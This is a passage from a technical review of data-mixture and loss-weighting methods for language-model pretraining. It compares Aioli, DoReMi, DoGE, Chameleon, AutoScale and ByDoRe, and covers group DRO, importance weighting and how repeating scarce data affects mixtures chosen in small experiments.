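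Skill-It, a 2023 method, measures those effects in advance. It trains one model on each domain alone and records the percentage by which the loss falls on every domain. During the main run, the score of domain j is

s_j = A_1j L_1 + A_2j L_2 + ... + A_Kj L_K

where A_ij is the relative fall in the loss on domain i after training on domain j alone, and L_i is the current loss on domain i. Training domains that help with the currently hardest domains gain weight. The method needs K extra training runs, and the table of effects stays fixed even though the effects may change as the model learns.

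Aioli, which Chen, Hu and colleagues developed, measures the effects during the main run. It divides training into rounds and assumes that within a round the loss on each domain falls linearly with the weights:

new L_i = old L_i − (A_i1 h_1 + A_i2 h_2 + ... + A_iK h_K)

At the start of each round, Aioli trains the model for short, interleaved intervals on mixtures that each consist almost entirely of one domain. It records how much each interval lowers the loss on held-out text from every domain and solves the resulting equations for A, where A_ij measures how much training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. The score of domain j is the sum of its column, A_1j + ... + A_Kj, which is the total improvement it brings. Aioli uses these scores to update the domain weights, then trains with the new weights for the rest of the round. It needs no extra training runs, but it has to evaluate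 the model often.

One measurement from the Aioli experiments shows why the pairwise effects matter. Partway through a run on GitHub and C4, the researchers fitted the following table:

| Fall in loss on | From training on GitHub | From training on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.119 | 0.027 |
| C4 | −0.010 | 0.104 |
| Total | 0.109 | 0.131 |

Training on GitHub slightly raised the loss on C4, while training on C4 lowered the loss on GitHub, so C4 should have had more weight. Fitting only each domain's effect on itself gave values of 0.135 for GitHub and 0.098 for C4, which would have favoured GitHub. Methods such as DoReMi, which ignore effects between domains, can therefore move the weights in the wrong direction.

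### Do these methods beat equal shares?

Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the methods with 160-million-parameter models on three pairs of SlimPajama domains, two triples and all seven domains together. They aimed to minimise average perplexity over the domains in each set, so a uniform mixture matches the target weights. The comparison included grid search, which tries ten mixtures and keeps the best, and the exponential law of Ye and colleagues. The table shows the change in perplexity relative to the uniform mixture, so negative numbers are improvements.

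| Method | Extra full-length runs | Sets improved, out of 6 | Best change | Worst change | Change with all 7 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 10 | 4 | −0.65 | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| Exponential law | 10 | 4 | −0.64 | +1.64 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It | One per domain | 5 | −0.73 | +0.55 | −0.18 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 | −0.39 | +6.90 | +0.70 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 | −0.68 | +1.84 | +0.95 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

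Aioli was the only method that beat equal shares on all six sets, although others had larger gains on some of them. With all seven domains, its gain was 0.24, less than 1% of a perplexity of 26.4. That may be little more than noise, since Wang and colleagues found an uncertainty of 0.17 on the same domains. Aioli's consistency across the six sets is better evidence than any single gain.

The researchers traced the failures to inaccurate scores. A linear law, which Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE implicitly assume, explained about 95% of the variation in loss over a short stretch of training, so the assumption was adequate. But the scores these methods calculated often differed from those the researchers measured directly. Across methods and domain sets, how closely the calculated scores matched the measured ones explained about half of the variation in improvement over equal shares. The linear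 law fit less well for a model that had already trained for a long time, explaining about 82% of the variation, so the assumption may be less safe late in a long run.

In a second test, each method had less computation for learning its weights, with short runs that together used half as much computation as the main run. Only 11 of the 30 resulting mixtures (five methods on six sets) beat the uniform mixture. When Aioli took over partway through the main run, 25 of the 30 beat it. The exponential law on all seven domains improved most, with perplexity falling from 37.7 to 25.7, compared with 26.4 for the uniform mixture. Part of this gain comes from dropping a bad mixture, because Aioli resets the weights to equal shares when it takes over.

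Methods that update the weights during a run also choose whatever helps most in the next round, which may not be best for the final model. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested this by splitting training into two halves and trying nine mixtures in each, for 81 schedules in all. For two of the three pairs of domains, choosing the best mixture for each half in turn gave the best overall result. For the third, GitHub and C4, this approach chose 60% GitHub followed by 40%, with a perplexity of 36.5, while the best schedule was 30% followed by 60%, with a perplexity of 34.7. This gap of 1.8 is about five times the improvement that Aioli achieved on that pair.

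Varying the weights over time does not always help. Fan and colleagues divided DoGE's weights into two, three or ten stages instead of averaging them over the whole run. Two or three stages brought no clear improvement in average perplexity, and ten made the model much worse.

### Why the results conflict

The Chameleon experiments favour these methods more than the Aioli experiments do. Xie, Tonin and Cevher trained a 684-million-parameter model on SlimPajama with each mixture. The table gives the mean of the seven domain perplexities, which they report, and the perplexity corresponding to the mean loss, which follows from their figures for each domain. Accuracy is the average over 13 benchmarks.

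| Mixture | Computation to find it, relative to Chameleon | Mean perplexity | Perplexity from mean loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 24.2 | 16.3 | 37.9% |
| DoReMi | 10 | 23.3 | 16.1 | 38.4% |
| DoGE | 5 | 22.3 | 16.1 | 39.4% |
| Chameleon | 1 | 22.3 | 15.9 | 39.6% |
| RegMix | 9 | 24.4 | 18.9 | 39.3% |
| Exponential law | 394 | 24.4 | 16.7 | 39.0% |

How much a method gains depends on how perplexity is averaged across domains. Chameleon's mixture lowers the mean perplexity by 8%, but lowers the perplexity computed from the mean loss by only 2%. A plain mean of perplexities is influenced most by web text and books, where perplexity is around 40, and very little by code, where it is around 4. Chameleon's mixture takes 61% of its data from those high-perplexity domains, compared with 43% for the uniform mixture.

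The comparison with RegMix and the exponential law also mixes different targets. Xie, Tonin and Cevher followed RegMix's original recipe, which minimises the loss on web pages alone, and it put 92% of the data there. It did badly on average perplexity but scored almost as well as Chameleon on the benchmarks. For the exponential law, they acknowledge using weights that Ye and colleagues had optimised for the Pile. The table therefore shows that those weights transfer poorly to a different target, but not how well the exponential law would do if fitted to this one.

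Results for the same method differ between studies even when the target and model size are the same. With proxy models trained for 10,000 steps, DoReMi did worse than equal domain weights in the DoGE experiments and slightly better in the Chameleon ones. Both used SlimPajama, with proxies of 82 million parameters and main models of 684 million. A likely cause is that DoReMi's weights depend on the details of the proxy runs. In the Chameleon experiments, it gave ArXiv 25% of the weight after 1,000 steps of proxy training and 6% after 10,000. Fan and colleagues found that training the proxies for 50,000 steps instead of 10,000 changed each domain's weight by eight percentage points on average.

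The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also affects which weights work well. Albalak and colleagues first used DoReMi's published weights for the Pile and got an average perplexity 0.7% worse than with the default mixture. Xie and colleagues had computed those weights with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, but Albalak and colleagues used about 50,000. Weights recomputed for the smaller vocabulary beat the default by 2.6%. Nobody involved could explain this effect.

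Fan and colleagues found that DoGE's weights barely changed with proxy size, but the method did worse than equal shares on five of the six sets in the Aioli test. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained with batches of only eight sequences, which makes gradients noisy and may have hurt DoGE because it relies on them. DoGE also produced a strange mixture in the Chameleon experiments on the Pile, with almost 40% of the weight on Hacker News, a small collection of forum discussions. Its benchmark accuracy was 36.7%, below the 38.2% of the hand-chosen default.

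The amount of training also differed, and it can change the best mixture. The pairs and triples in the Aioli test used about 80 million tokens, and DoReMi's main experiment used about 100 billion.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. DoReMi and Online Data Mixing report the largest gains, both on the Pile and relative to its hand-chosen default mixture. Chameleon lowered mean perplexity on the Pile from 23.1 to 19.9 relative to the same baseline. None of these three experiments included a uniform mixture of the Pile's domains, although a uniform mixture was the hardest baseline to beat on SlimPajama.

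## Does weighting the loss do the same as changing the data?

DoReMi, DoGE and the other reweighting methods all produce domain weights, which a developer can apply by sampling or by weighting the loss. Both give the same training step on average, but they differ in how noisy each step is and how many different examples the model sees. In some networks, the loss weights eventually have almost no effect.

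### The same average step with different noise

Suppose a training batch contains 100 code examples, and the developer wants code to count twice as much. The developer can multiply the loss on those examples by 2 or put 200 code examples in the batch. If g is the average gradient of a code example, the gradients add up to about 200g either way. But if a single example's gradient varies around g with variance v², the sum over 200 separate examples has variance 200v², while doubling 100 gradients gives 2² × 100v² = 400v². Weighting produces twice the variance because it doubles each gradient's deviation from g.

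Loss weights can also reduce noise if the developer chooses them together with the sampling. Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, treat the two as separate controls. Let m_i be the factor on domain i's loss, and let p_i = h_i m_i be the domain's share of the training objective, with the factors scaled so that these shares sum to one. If a batch has b_i examples from domain i, the variance of its gradient is

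p_1² v_1² / b_1 + ... + p_K² v_K² / b_K

For a fixed batch size, this variance is lowest when b_i is proportional to p_i v_i. Suppose two domains should each make up half of the objective, and v_i is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. A batch of 100 examples split 50/50 gives a variance of 0.050. Taking 25 examples from the first domain and 75 from the second, with loss factors of 2 and 2/3 to keep the objective the same, gives a variance of 0.040.

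More examples also add information, which a loss weight cannot do. In the regression model that Wu and colleagues used to study how fast the loss falls as the data grows, the information from n_i examples is proportional to n_i/σ_i² times the variance of the inputs, where σ_i² is the variance of the label noise. Doubling n_i therefore doubles the information. Multiplying the squared errors by m_i is equivalent to multiplying the inputs and labels by √m_i. This multiplies both the input variance and the noise variance by m_i, so the factor cancels and the information stays the same.

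Loss weights can still help a training method use the information it has. If all domains follow the same linear function but some have noisier labels, a 1935 theorem implies that the best weight for domain i is proportional to 1/σ_i², where σ_i² is the variance of its label noise. Suppose a model estimates one number from 100 measurements with a noise variance of 1 and 100 with a noise variance of 20. The plain average has an error variance of 0.053. Weighting each measurement by 1/σ_i² lowers this to 0.0095, the minimum for any weighted average. Collecting another 100 of the cleaner measurements and keeping the same weighting lowers it to 0.0049.

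Salmani and colleagues tested both controls only on small models. *Commute Your Domains* (2025), a paper on training with several domains, describes sampling and gradient weighting as equivalent in theory, but uses sampling because it works better in practice.

### Why loss weights can stop working

Statisticians have long weighted the loss to correct for differences between training and test data, a method called importance weighting. If domain i makes up a share h_i of the training data and w_i of the test data, multiplying its loss by w_i/h_i makes the average training loss an estimate of the test loss. The method suits simple models because they can't fit every example, and the weights determine where they make mistakes. A large neural network can often fit every training example, so there are no training errors for the weights to trade off.

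In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes over the data, the weights and the predictions had no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the models with different weights agreed on a test image's label, about the same as the 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point. Removing training images of one class changed the predictions, and loss weights failed to correct for the resulting imbalance.

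A simple classifier shows why the effect fades. Suppose it gives each input x the score sx + b and must separate an example at x = 1 from one at x = −1. Once it classifies both confidently, their losses are about e^(−(s+b)) and e^(−(s−b)). If the first loss is multiplied by 256, the b that minimises their sum is half the natural logarithm of 256, or about 2.8. The boundary between the classes is where the score is zero, at x = −b/s. When s is 5, the boundary is at about −0.55, so the heavily weighted class gets most of the space between the examples. But training can always lower the loss further by increasing s. When s reaches 50, the boundary is at about −0.055, and it moves closer to the midpoint as s grows.

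If a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier that keeps training on the same examples approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples of each class. Its position depends only on where those nearest examples are, so weighting or repeating examples makes no difference in the long run. Deleting the nearest examples, however, can move the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed this argument into a formal theory.

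The weights' effect fades only if s can grow and training lasts long enough. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, limits the growth of s and restored part of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not penalise large parameters, did not restore it. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the predictions under extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers usually stop after three or four. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarises theoretical work showing that weights can still affect how well a model generalises after a limited number of training steps.

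### Small groups in classification

The fading effect of loss weights is a particular problem when a developer wants good results on a small group of examples. Waterbirds, a standard test of this, consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and a network can classify almost all the training images by background alone. Researchers measure worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

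Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise the highest loss of any group. DoReMi's minimax update applies the same idea to excess loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compares group DRO with standard training on Waterbirds, CelebA (celebrity photographs classified by hair colour, with few blond men) and MultiNLI (sentence pairs that may contradict each other). The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

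| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until it fits the data | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, until it fits the data | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Standard, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so group DRO has little left to improve. Stopping early keeps the training loss above zero, and group DRO then improves on the small groups, which standard training fits poorly. A strong L2 penalty had a similar effect on the two image datasets, where group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.7%.

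Weighting the loss can work less well in larger models. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, weighted each group's loss by the inverse of its frequency and varied the size of the network. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, but the error rose above 60% for networks large enough to fit the training set. They explain this by the tendency of large networks to learn solutions that memorise few examples. On the Waterbirds dataset, a network that relies on the background has to memorise only 56 exceptions, fewer examples than it would memorise if it learned to recognise the birds. Discarding most of the examples in the majority groups removes this shortcut, and large networks trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as small ones trained on all of it. *Why does Throwing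 Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that such balancing helps a maximum-margin classifier when the data has heavy tails, because a larger group then contains more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller group.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found simple balancing hard to beat in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random settings for each method and chose the best one by worst-group accuracy on separate data. They added CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not.

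| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Sampling all groups equally often | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Cutting all groups to the size of the smallest | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Cutting the groups to equal size performed as well as group DRO, within the error bars, on every dataset except MultiNLI, and each pass over the data took about an eighth of the time. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its misleading pattern, words such as "never", occurs in only a small part of the data, so balancing does more harm than good. The careful tuning also raised standard training on Waterbirds to 85.5%. Much of group DRO's earlier advantage there therefore came from a weak baseline.

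Equal sampling keeps all the data and repeats the rare examples, so in a long run it behaves like loss weighting. Without early stopping or strong regularisation, equal sampling lost 12 points of worst-group accuracy on average and group DRO lost 10.3, while cutting the larger groups down lost only 1.5. But when training stops early, equal sampling resembles cutting. The best CelebA model trained with equal sampling stopped after about three passes, when it had seen only 44% of the majority examples.

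Some methods change the training distribution without their designers intending it. Mixup trains a model on blends of two examples and their labels, and selective mixup chooses the pairs by a rule, such as that they must come from different classes. With two classes, every such pair contains one example of each, so a dataset split 77/23 becomes a 50/50 one. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, isolated the effect of this resampling by choosing pairs in the same way but training on the examples unblended. Resampling explained some or all of the gain on each of the five datasets they studied, and all of it on Waterbirds. On a set of yearbook portraits, blending examples of the same class, which does not change the class balance, also improved performance, and combining it with balanced sampling worked best.

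### Loss weights in language-model pretraining

In October 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, reported large gains from loss weights in pretraining, the main phase of training on general text. Their method, LARE, keeps the sampled data fixed and gives each domain a loss factor of

m_i = L_i^(−1/2) / (s_1 L_1^(−1/2) + ... + s_K L_K^(−1/2))

Here L_i is a running average of the training loss on domain i, and s_i is the domain's share of the tokens that count towards the loss. The denominator keeps the average factor at one. Unlike group DRO, the method gives less weight to domains with a high loss. Li and colleagues justify this with a simple classification model in which gradient noise grows with the square root of the loss, so the factors make the domains about equally noisy. They present this model as motivation for the formula, not as a law for language models.

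Most of their experiments use a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on web text and mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tested it on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one set of runs on 30 billion tokens, with seven web tokens for every mathematics token, the factor on mathematics settled at about 2.4 times the factor on web text. This raised the GSM8K score from 27.7 to 39.8 and the MMLU score from 31.4 to 32.2.

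The same experiments include runs with fixed loss factors and runs with other data mixtures, so the two ways of favouring mathematics can be compared directly. All the runs in this table use 30 billion tokens and the same optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates.

| Web text : mathematics | Relative loss factor on mathematics | Mathematics' share of the objective | MMLU | GSM8K |
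|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:1 | 1 | 10% | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| 7:1 | 2 | 18% | 32.3 | 38.6 |
| 3:1 | 1 | 20% | 32.2 | 43.7 |
| 3:1 | 2 | 34% | 32.2 | 51.4 |
| 7:1 | 7 | 44% | 31.2 | 49.0 |
| 1:1 | 1 | 44% | 31.7 | 59.9 |

The last two rows give mathematics the same share of the objective, but the 1:1 run trained on 15 billion mathematics tokens and the 7:1 run on only 3.75 billion. The 1:1 run scored 10.9 points higher on GSM8K. With two other optimisers, the gaps were 7.6 and 13.3 points. Loss weighting alone produced between 59% and 71% of the gain from the extra data. These figures probably understate what weighting can do, because the weighting began only after 20,000 of the 57,220 training steps.

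Loss weights helped more when added to a good mixture than when used instead of one. At a 3:1 ratio, doubling the loss weight on mathematics raised GSM8K by 7.7 points and left MMLU unchanged. Loss weights also help when there is no new text left in a domain. In the longest runs, on 240 billion tokens, the researchers used 15 billion of the 17.2 billion mathematics tokens they had collected, so they could not have raised the share of mathematics much without repeating text. In those runs, which also included code, LARE raised GSM8K from 29.7 to 46.8, the MATH benchmark from 15.8 to 24.8 and MBPP, a test of short programs, from 9.8 to 15.4.

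Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences, including most of those on MMLU, may be noise. LARE did not help the smallest model (124 million parameters), which scored below 3% on GSM8K with or without it. With equal amounts of web text and mathematics, LARE lowered MMLU scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points under all three optimisers. Li and colleagues also prove, for a regression model with two unrelated domains, that changing the mixture with a single learning rate cannot beat well-chosen loss weights on both domains at once. The proof relies on each domain's best achievable loss falling as its share of the batch rises, so it also implies that a domain benefits from more examples.

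### Why a single pass may be different

The effect of loss weights fades in classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, but a language model in pretraining comes nowhere near a perfect fit. Text is never fully predictable, and a model with 1.6 billion parameters cannot memorise 240 billion tokens, so the loss on every domain stays well above zero. The domains therefore keep competing for the model's capacity, and the weights keep affecting the outcome. Many pretraining runs also use most of their text only once, whereas in Byrd and Lipton's classifier experiments the effect of the weights faded over dozens or hundreds of passes.

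When a model sees new text at every step, its training loss is also a fair measure of how well it predicts unseen text. Salmani and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore estimate loss weights from each batch just before training on it. This does not work for a network that has memorised its data, because its training loss is close to zero even on groups where it fails at test time. The same problem could arise in pretraining if the run repeats a small domain many times.

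## Does a mixture chosen in small runs stay best in large ones?

Most of the methods so far choose a mixture with small models or short runs and then use it in a large run. This works if the best mixture at small scale is also the best at large scale, an assumption the RegMix researchers call rank invariance. Developers still rely on it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing a mixture with about 60 proxy models of 0.5 billion parameters each, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each new data source with smaller models and fewer tokens before a large run.

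Some evidence supports the assumption. RegMix's one-million-parameter models closely predicted how mixtures would rank at a billion parameters. *RegMix-D* (2026), an extension that changes the mixture during the run, found that enlarging the proxy models from 1 million to 120 million parameters changed the final model's average benchmark score by at most 0.05 points. But a high correlation over many random mixtures mostly shows that small runs can tell good mixtures from bad ones. A developer has to choose among the few best, where the differences are small and the order changes easily.

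### How often do small experiments pick the right data?

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often small experiments lead to the wrong choice of training data. They trained models on 25 data recipes, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Some recipes differ in their mixture, for example by leaving out code or blending two collections in different proportions. Others differ in how strictly a filter selects web pages. Every model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on about 100 billion tokens.

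The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether a small experiment correctly predicted which recipe would have the higher average accuracy on ten benchmarks at a billion parameters. Guessing would be right half the time. Ranking the recipes with 150-million-parameter models was right for about 80% of pairs, using about 2% of the computation of the billion-parameter runs.

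Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several small sizes did no better than ranking recipes at one size with the same computation. In principle they should do better, because a ranking at one size cannot show that one recipe will overtake another at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues did see trends cross often, but could not easily separate real crossings from noise. For some recipes, accuracy had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points across billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds. Some of the wrong choices were therefore probably between recipes of nearly equal quality, where a mistake matters little.

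The reliability of small experiments also depends on the benchmark. On the easier ARC questions, runs using a hundred-thousandth of the full computation produced usable rankings of the recipes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, there was almost no usable ranking until the models were close to full scale. On two code benchmarks, small models were too weak for their accuracy to be useful, but rankings based on the probability they assigned to correct answers were right about 80% of the time. Using probability instead of accuracy did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

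### Rankings that change as the budget grows

Under the allocation rule for independent domains, the best mixture shifts with the budget if the loss falls faster in some domains than in others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *AutoScale*, built a method on this effect. At a small budget, they approximate the validation loss by

L(h) = Σ [(D_i0 + h_i D)^(−a_i) + E_i]

Here D_i0 is the amount of domain i's data equivalent to the data from the other domains, a_i is the rate at which more data from domain i helps, and E_i is a floor. Fitting the formula takes 2K + 1 runs: one with equal shares, and two for each of the K domains, one with more of its data and one with less.

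Kang and colleagues fitted the formula for a 774-million-parameter model on the seven domains of RedPajama, once at 0.3 billion tokens and once at 1.2 billion. They then trained the model with each resulting mixture at both budgets. The table gives the test perplexity.

| Mixture | 0.3 billion tokens | 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| RegMix, chosen at 0.3 billion | 46.56 | 27.86 |
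| AutoScale's formula, chosen at 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| AutoScale's formula, chosen at 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each of the formula's two mixtures was better at the budget it was chosen for, so the ranking reversed. But at 1.2 billion tokens, four times the smaller budget, the gap was only 0.12, and the mixture chosen at the smaller budget still gave about 90% of the improvement over equal shares.

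AutoScale predicts the best mixture for budgets too large to test by extrapolating from two smaller ones. If the loss is a sum of power laws, one for each domain, the best number of tokens from each domain grows by its own factor between the two budgets. Multiplying by the same factors again gives the best allocation at a larger budget. Suppose the best allocation of 1 billion tokens is 0.5 billion each of encyclopedia and web text, and the best allocation of 4 billion is 1.6 billion of encyclopedia text and 2.4 billion of web text. The factors are 3.2 and 4.8, so the next allocation is 5.1 billion and 11.5 billion. The encyclopedia's share falls from 50% to 40% and then to 31%.

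In the AutoScale experiments, Wikipedia and scientific papers had large shares of the mixture at small budgets, and the two web collections gained as the budget grew. Kang and colleagues suggest that web text covers more topics and styles, so the model keeps learning from it for longer. They assume a large pool of text in every domain, so repeated text does not explain the shift.

It is less clear that AutoScale's extrapolated mixture is better. At 3 billion tokens, its mean perplexity over the seven domains was 21.1, against 21.7 for both RegMix and a uniform mixture that had 30% more tokens. However, as with Chameleon, the result depends on how perplexity is averaged. Averaging the losses before converting to perplexity gives 19.2 for AutoScale, 18.8 for RegMix and 18.5 for the uniform mixture, which puts AutoScale last. AutoScale did better on C4 and books but worse on code and scientific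 papers. It had the highest average score on eight benchmarks, at 47.5% against 46.4% for RegMix.

Extrapolated curves can also be wrong. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared domains in small runs and again with ten times as much data, and the ranking of the domains reversed. They also fitted power laws to the small-scale losses on Stack Exchange and Hacker News, but the actual losses at ten times the data were far from the predicted curves.

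Their own method, ByDoRe, fits no formula for how the loss depends on the mixture or the budget. It learns a probability distribution over mixtures while a small proxy model trains:

1. Measure the proxy's current loss on a small batch from each domain.
2. Feed these losses to a small neural network, which sets the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of shares that sum to one.
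3. Draw a mixture from the distribution and train the proxy on a batch with those proportions.
4. Adjust the network in the direction that lowers the proxy's loss on validation text.

The final mixture is the average of the distribution. Yuan and colleagues found that the weights changed much more smoothly than DoReMi's, which jumped from batch to batch. They also found that applying the weights through sampling gave a lower validation loss than applying them through loss weighting.

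Yuan and colleagues used ByDoRe with a one-million-parameter proxy to set domain weights for billion-parameter models, which they trained on 150 billion tokens. When the training data came from 17 domains of the Pile, ByDoRe averaged 48.5% across 13 benchmarks, RegMix 48.2%, DoReMi 47.9% and AutoScale 46.2%. ByDoRe's lead over RegMix was small, but its search took less than 1% of the computation. When the data came only from GitHub code and Enron emails, ByDoRe scored 38.4%, DoReMi 38.2%, hand-chosen weights 37.7%, AutoScale 35.5% and RegMix 33.2%.

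These results show that a method can do badly when its assumption about scale fails. They do not show that ByDoRe avoids the problem, because it too takes its mixture from a model with a thousandth of the parameters, trained on a tiny fraction of the tokens. The Enron result may also have a simpler cause, which is repetition. The emails are one of the smallest domains in the Pile, so a 150-billion-token run that gives them a sizeable share must repeat them many times, while a short proxy run barely repeats them.

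### Repetition mismatch

If a domain has T_i different tokens and makes up a share h_i of the mixture, its repetition rate is r_i = h_i × D / T_i, so a longer run (a larger budget D) with the same mixture repeats a small dataset more often. WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles, has 117 million tokens. At a 15% share, a run of 10 billion tokens passes over it about 13 times, while a test run one sixteenth as long doesn't get through it once. The test run therefore measures the value of fresh WikiText, but the best mixture for the full run depends on the value of text the model has already seen a dozen times. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, argue that this is a main reason why mixtures chosen in small experiments fail at scale.

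Their remedy is to shrink the datasets along with the run. A test run one sixteenth as long uses one sixteenth of the documents from each source. h_i D and T_i fall by the same factor, so r_i stays the same for every mixture.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by mixing WikiText with FineWeb, a web collection so large that no run repeated any of it. They measured loss only on WikiText, so w gave no weight to web text. The full runs used 3.74 billion tokens, and the researchers varied the WikiText share in steps of five percentage points. For the largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, or about five passes over it.

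In test runs one sixteenth as long, without matched repetition, the same model did best on pure WikiText, 85 percentage points above the right share. At that length, training on pure WikiText makes only two passes over the data, so repetition does little harm and adding web text helps little. With matched repetition, the test runs missed the right share by 10 points. When 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed replaced WikiText, the errors were 70 points without matching and 15 with it.

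The alternative is to run ordinary tests at several budgets, fit a straight line to the best number of repetitions and extrapolate it to the full budget. The table gives each approach's error in the predicted share on WikiText, in percentage points. The test budgets are 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of the full budget, and each column adds the next larger budget.

| Model size | Repetition matched? | 1 budget | 2 budgets | 3 budgets | 4 budgets |
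|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | No | 25 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 30 million | Yes | 55 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| 124 million | No | 65 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 124 million | Yes | 20 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 1.17 billion | No | 85 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.17 billion | Yes | 10 | 10 | 22 | 11 |

Matching helps most when the developer can run only the shortest tests. With two budgets, ordinary extrapolation is as good or better at all three model sizes, and with three or four budgets it is clearly better for the largest model. But testing one mixture takes 6% of the full run's tokens with one budget, 19% with two, 44% with three and 94% with four. These differences matter a good deal because the developer has to repeat the tests for every mixture tried.

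Matching fails for the smallest model even when extrapolation works. The 30-million-parameter model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText in the full run. A test on one sixteenth of WikiText uses about 7 million tokens, and Zhou and colleagues argue that this gives a small model, which learns little from each pass, too few different tokens to learn from.

When the mixture included both WikiText and PubMed, runs at one short token budget were not enough to predict the best mixture. For a model with 757 million parameters, the predicted share of web text was 85%, but the best was 65%, and the error raised the average loss on the two curated sources from 2.77 to 2.85. Adding runs at a second budget recovered the best mixture. All these experiments keep the model size fixed and vary only the number of tokens, so they do not show whether a small model can be used to choose the mixture for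 a larger one.

### How often can a model reuse scarce data?

Matching repetition rates avoids the problem without describing it. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues give a formula for it, based on more than 2,000 training runs with 101 to 805 million parameters. Each run mixes a scarce domain, such as a limited amount of German, with plentiful text, such as English web pages. The loss on the scarce domain is

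L = E + A/N^α + B N^δ / D_eff^β + γh

where h is the scarce domain's share. D_eff is the effective amount of data, which replaces the token count D of the Chinchilla law:

D_eff = (1 − h) D + τ T [1 + s (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/s))]

T is the number of different tokens in the scarce domain and r is its repetition rate. Plentiful text counts in full, because the run never repeats it. The first pass over the scarce text also counts in full, but later passes count for less and less, and together they never count for more than s extra passes. τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a plentiful one. γh is a penalty that grows with the scarce domain's share, and N^δ makes a shortage of data hurt larger models more.

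Suppose the budget is 10 billion tokens, the scarce domain has 100 million, and s is 10. At a 15% share, the run passes over the scarce text 15 times, which is worth 0.85 billion tokens of fresh text. At a 30% share, it makes 30 passes, worth only 1.04 billion. The extra 0.19 billion displaces 1.5 billion tokens of plentiful text, so the larger share is worthwhile only if a fresh scarce token is worth at least about eight plentiful ones, even before counting γh.

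Across the experiments, the best number of passes rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. Developers often limit passes to four, based on a 2023 study in which Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on a single repeated dataset. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the plentiful text, which keeps supplying new tokens and so delays overfitting, when a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text.

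But the two figures measure different things. Repeated text remains nearly as good as new text for roughly four passes. When there is no new text from the scarce domain, the loss on that domain is lowest at fifteen to twenty passes. The 2023 study also found useful gains up to about 16 passes, so the two results differ less than they seem to.

The best number of passes over the data also varies a good deal. Zhou and colleagues found it was about five for their largest models, but those runs had about three tokens per parameter, compared with about a hundred for Sedova and colleagues. Larger models overfit sooner and do best with fewer passes, although they still reach a lower loss. With 50 million German tokens, the best German share was 9.5% for a model of 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one of 539 million.

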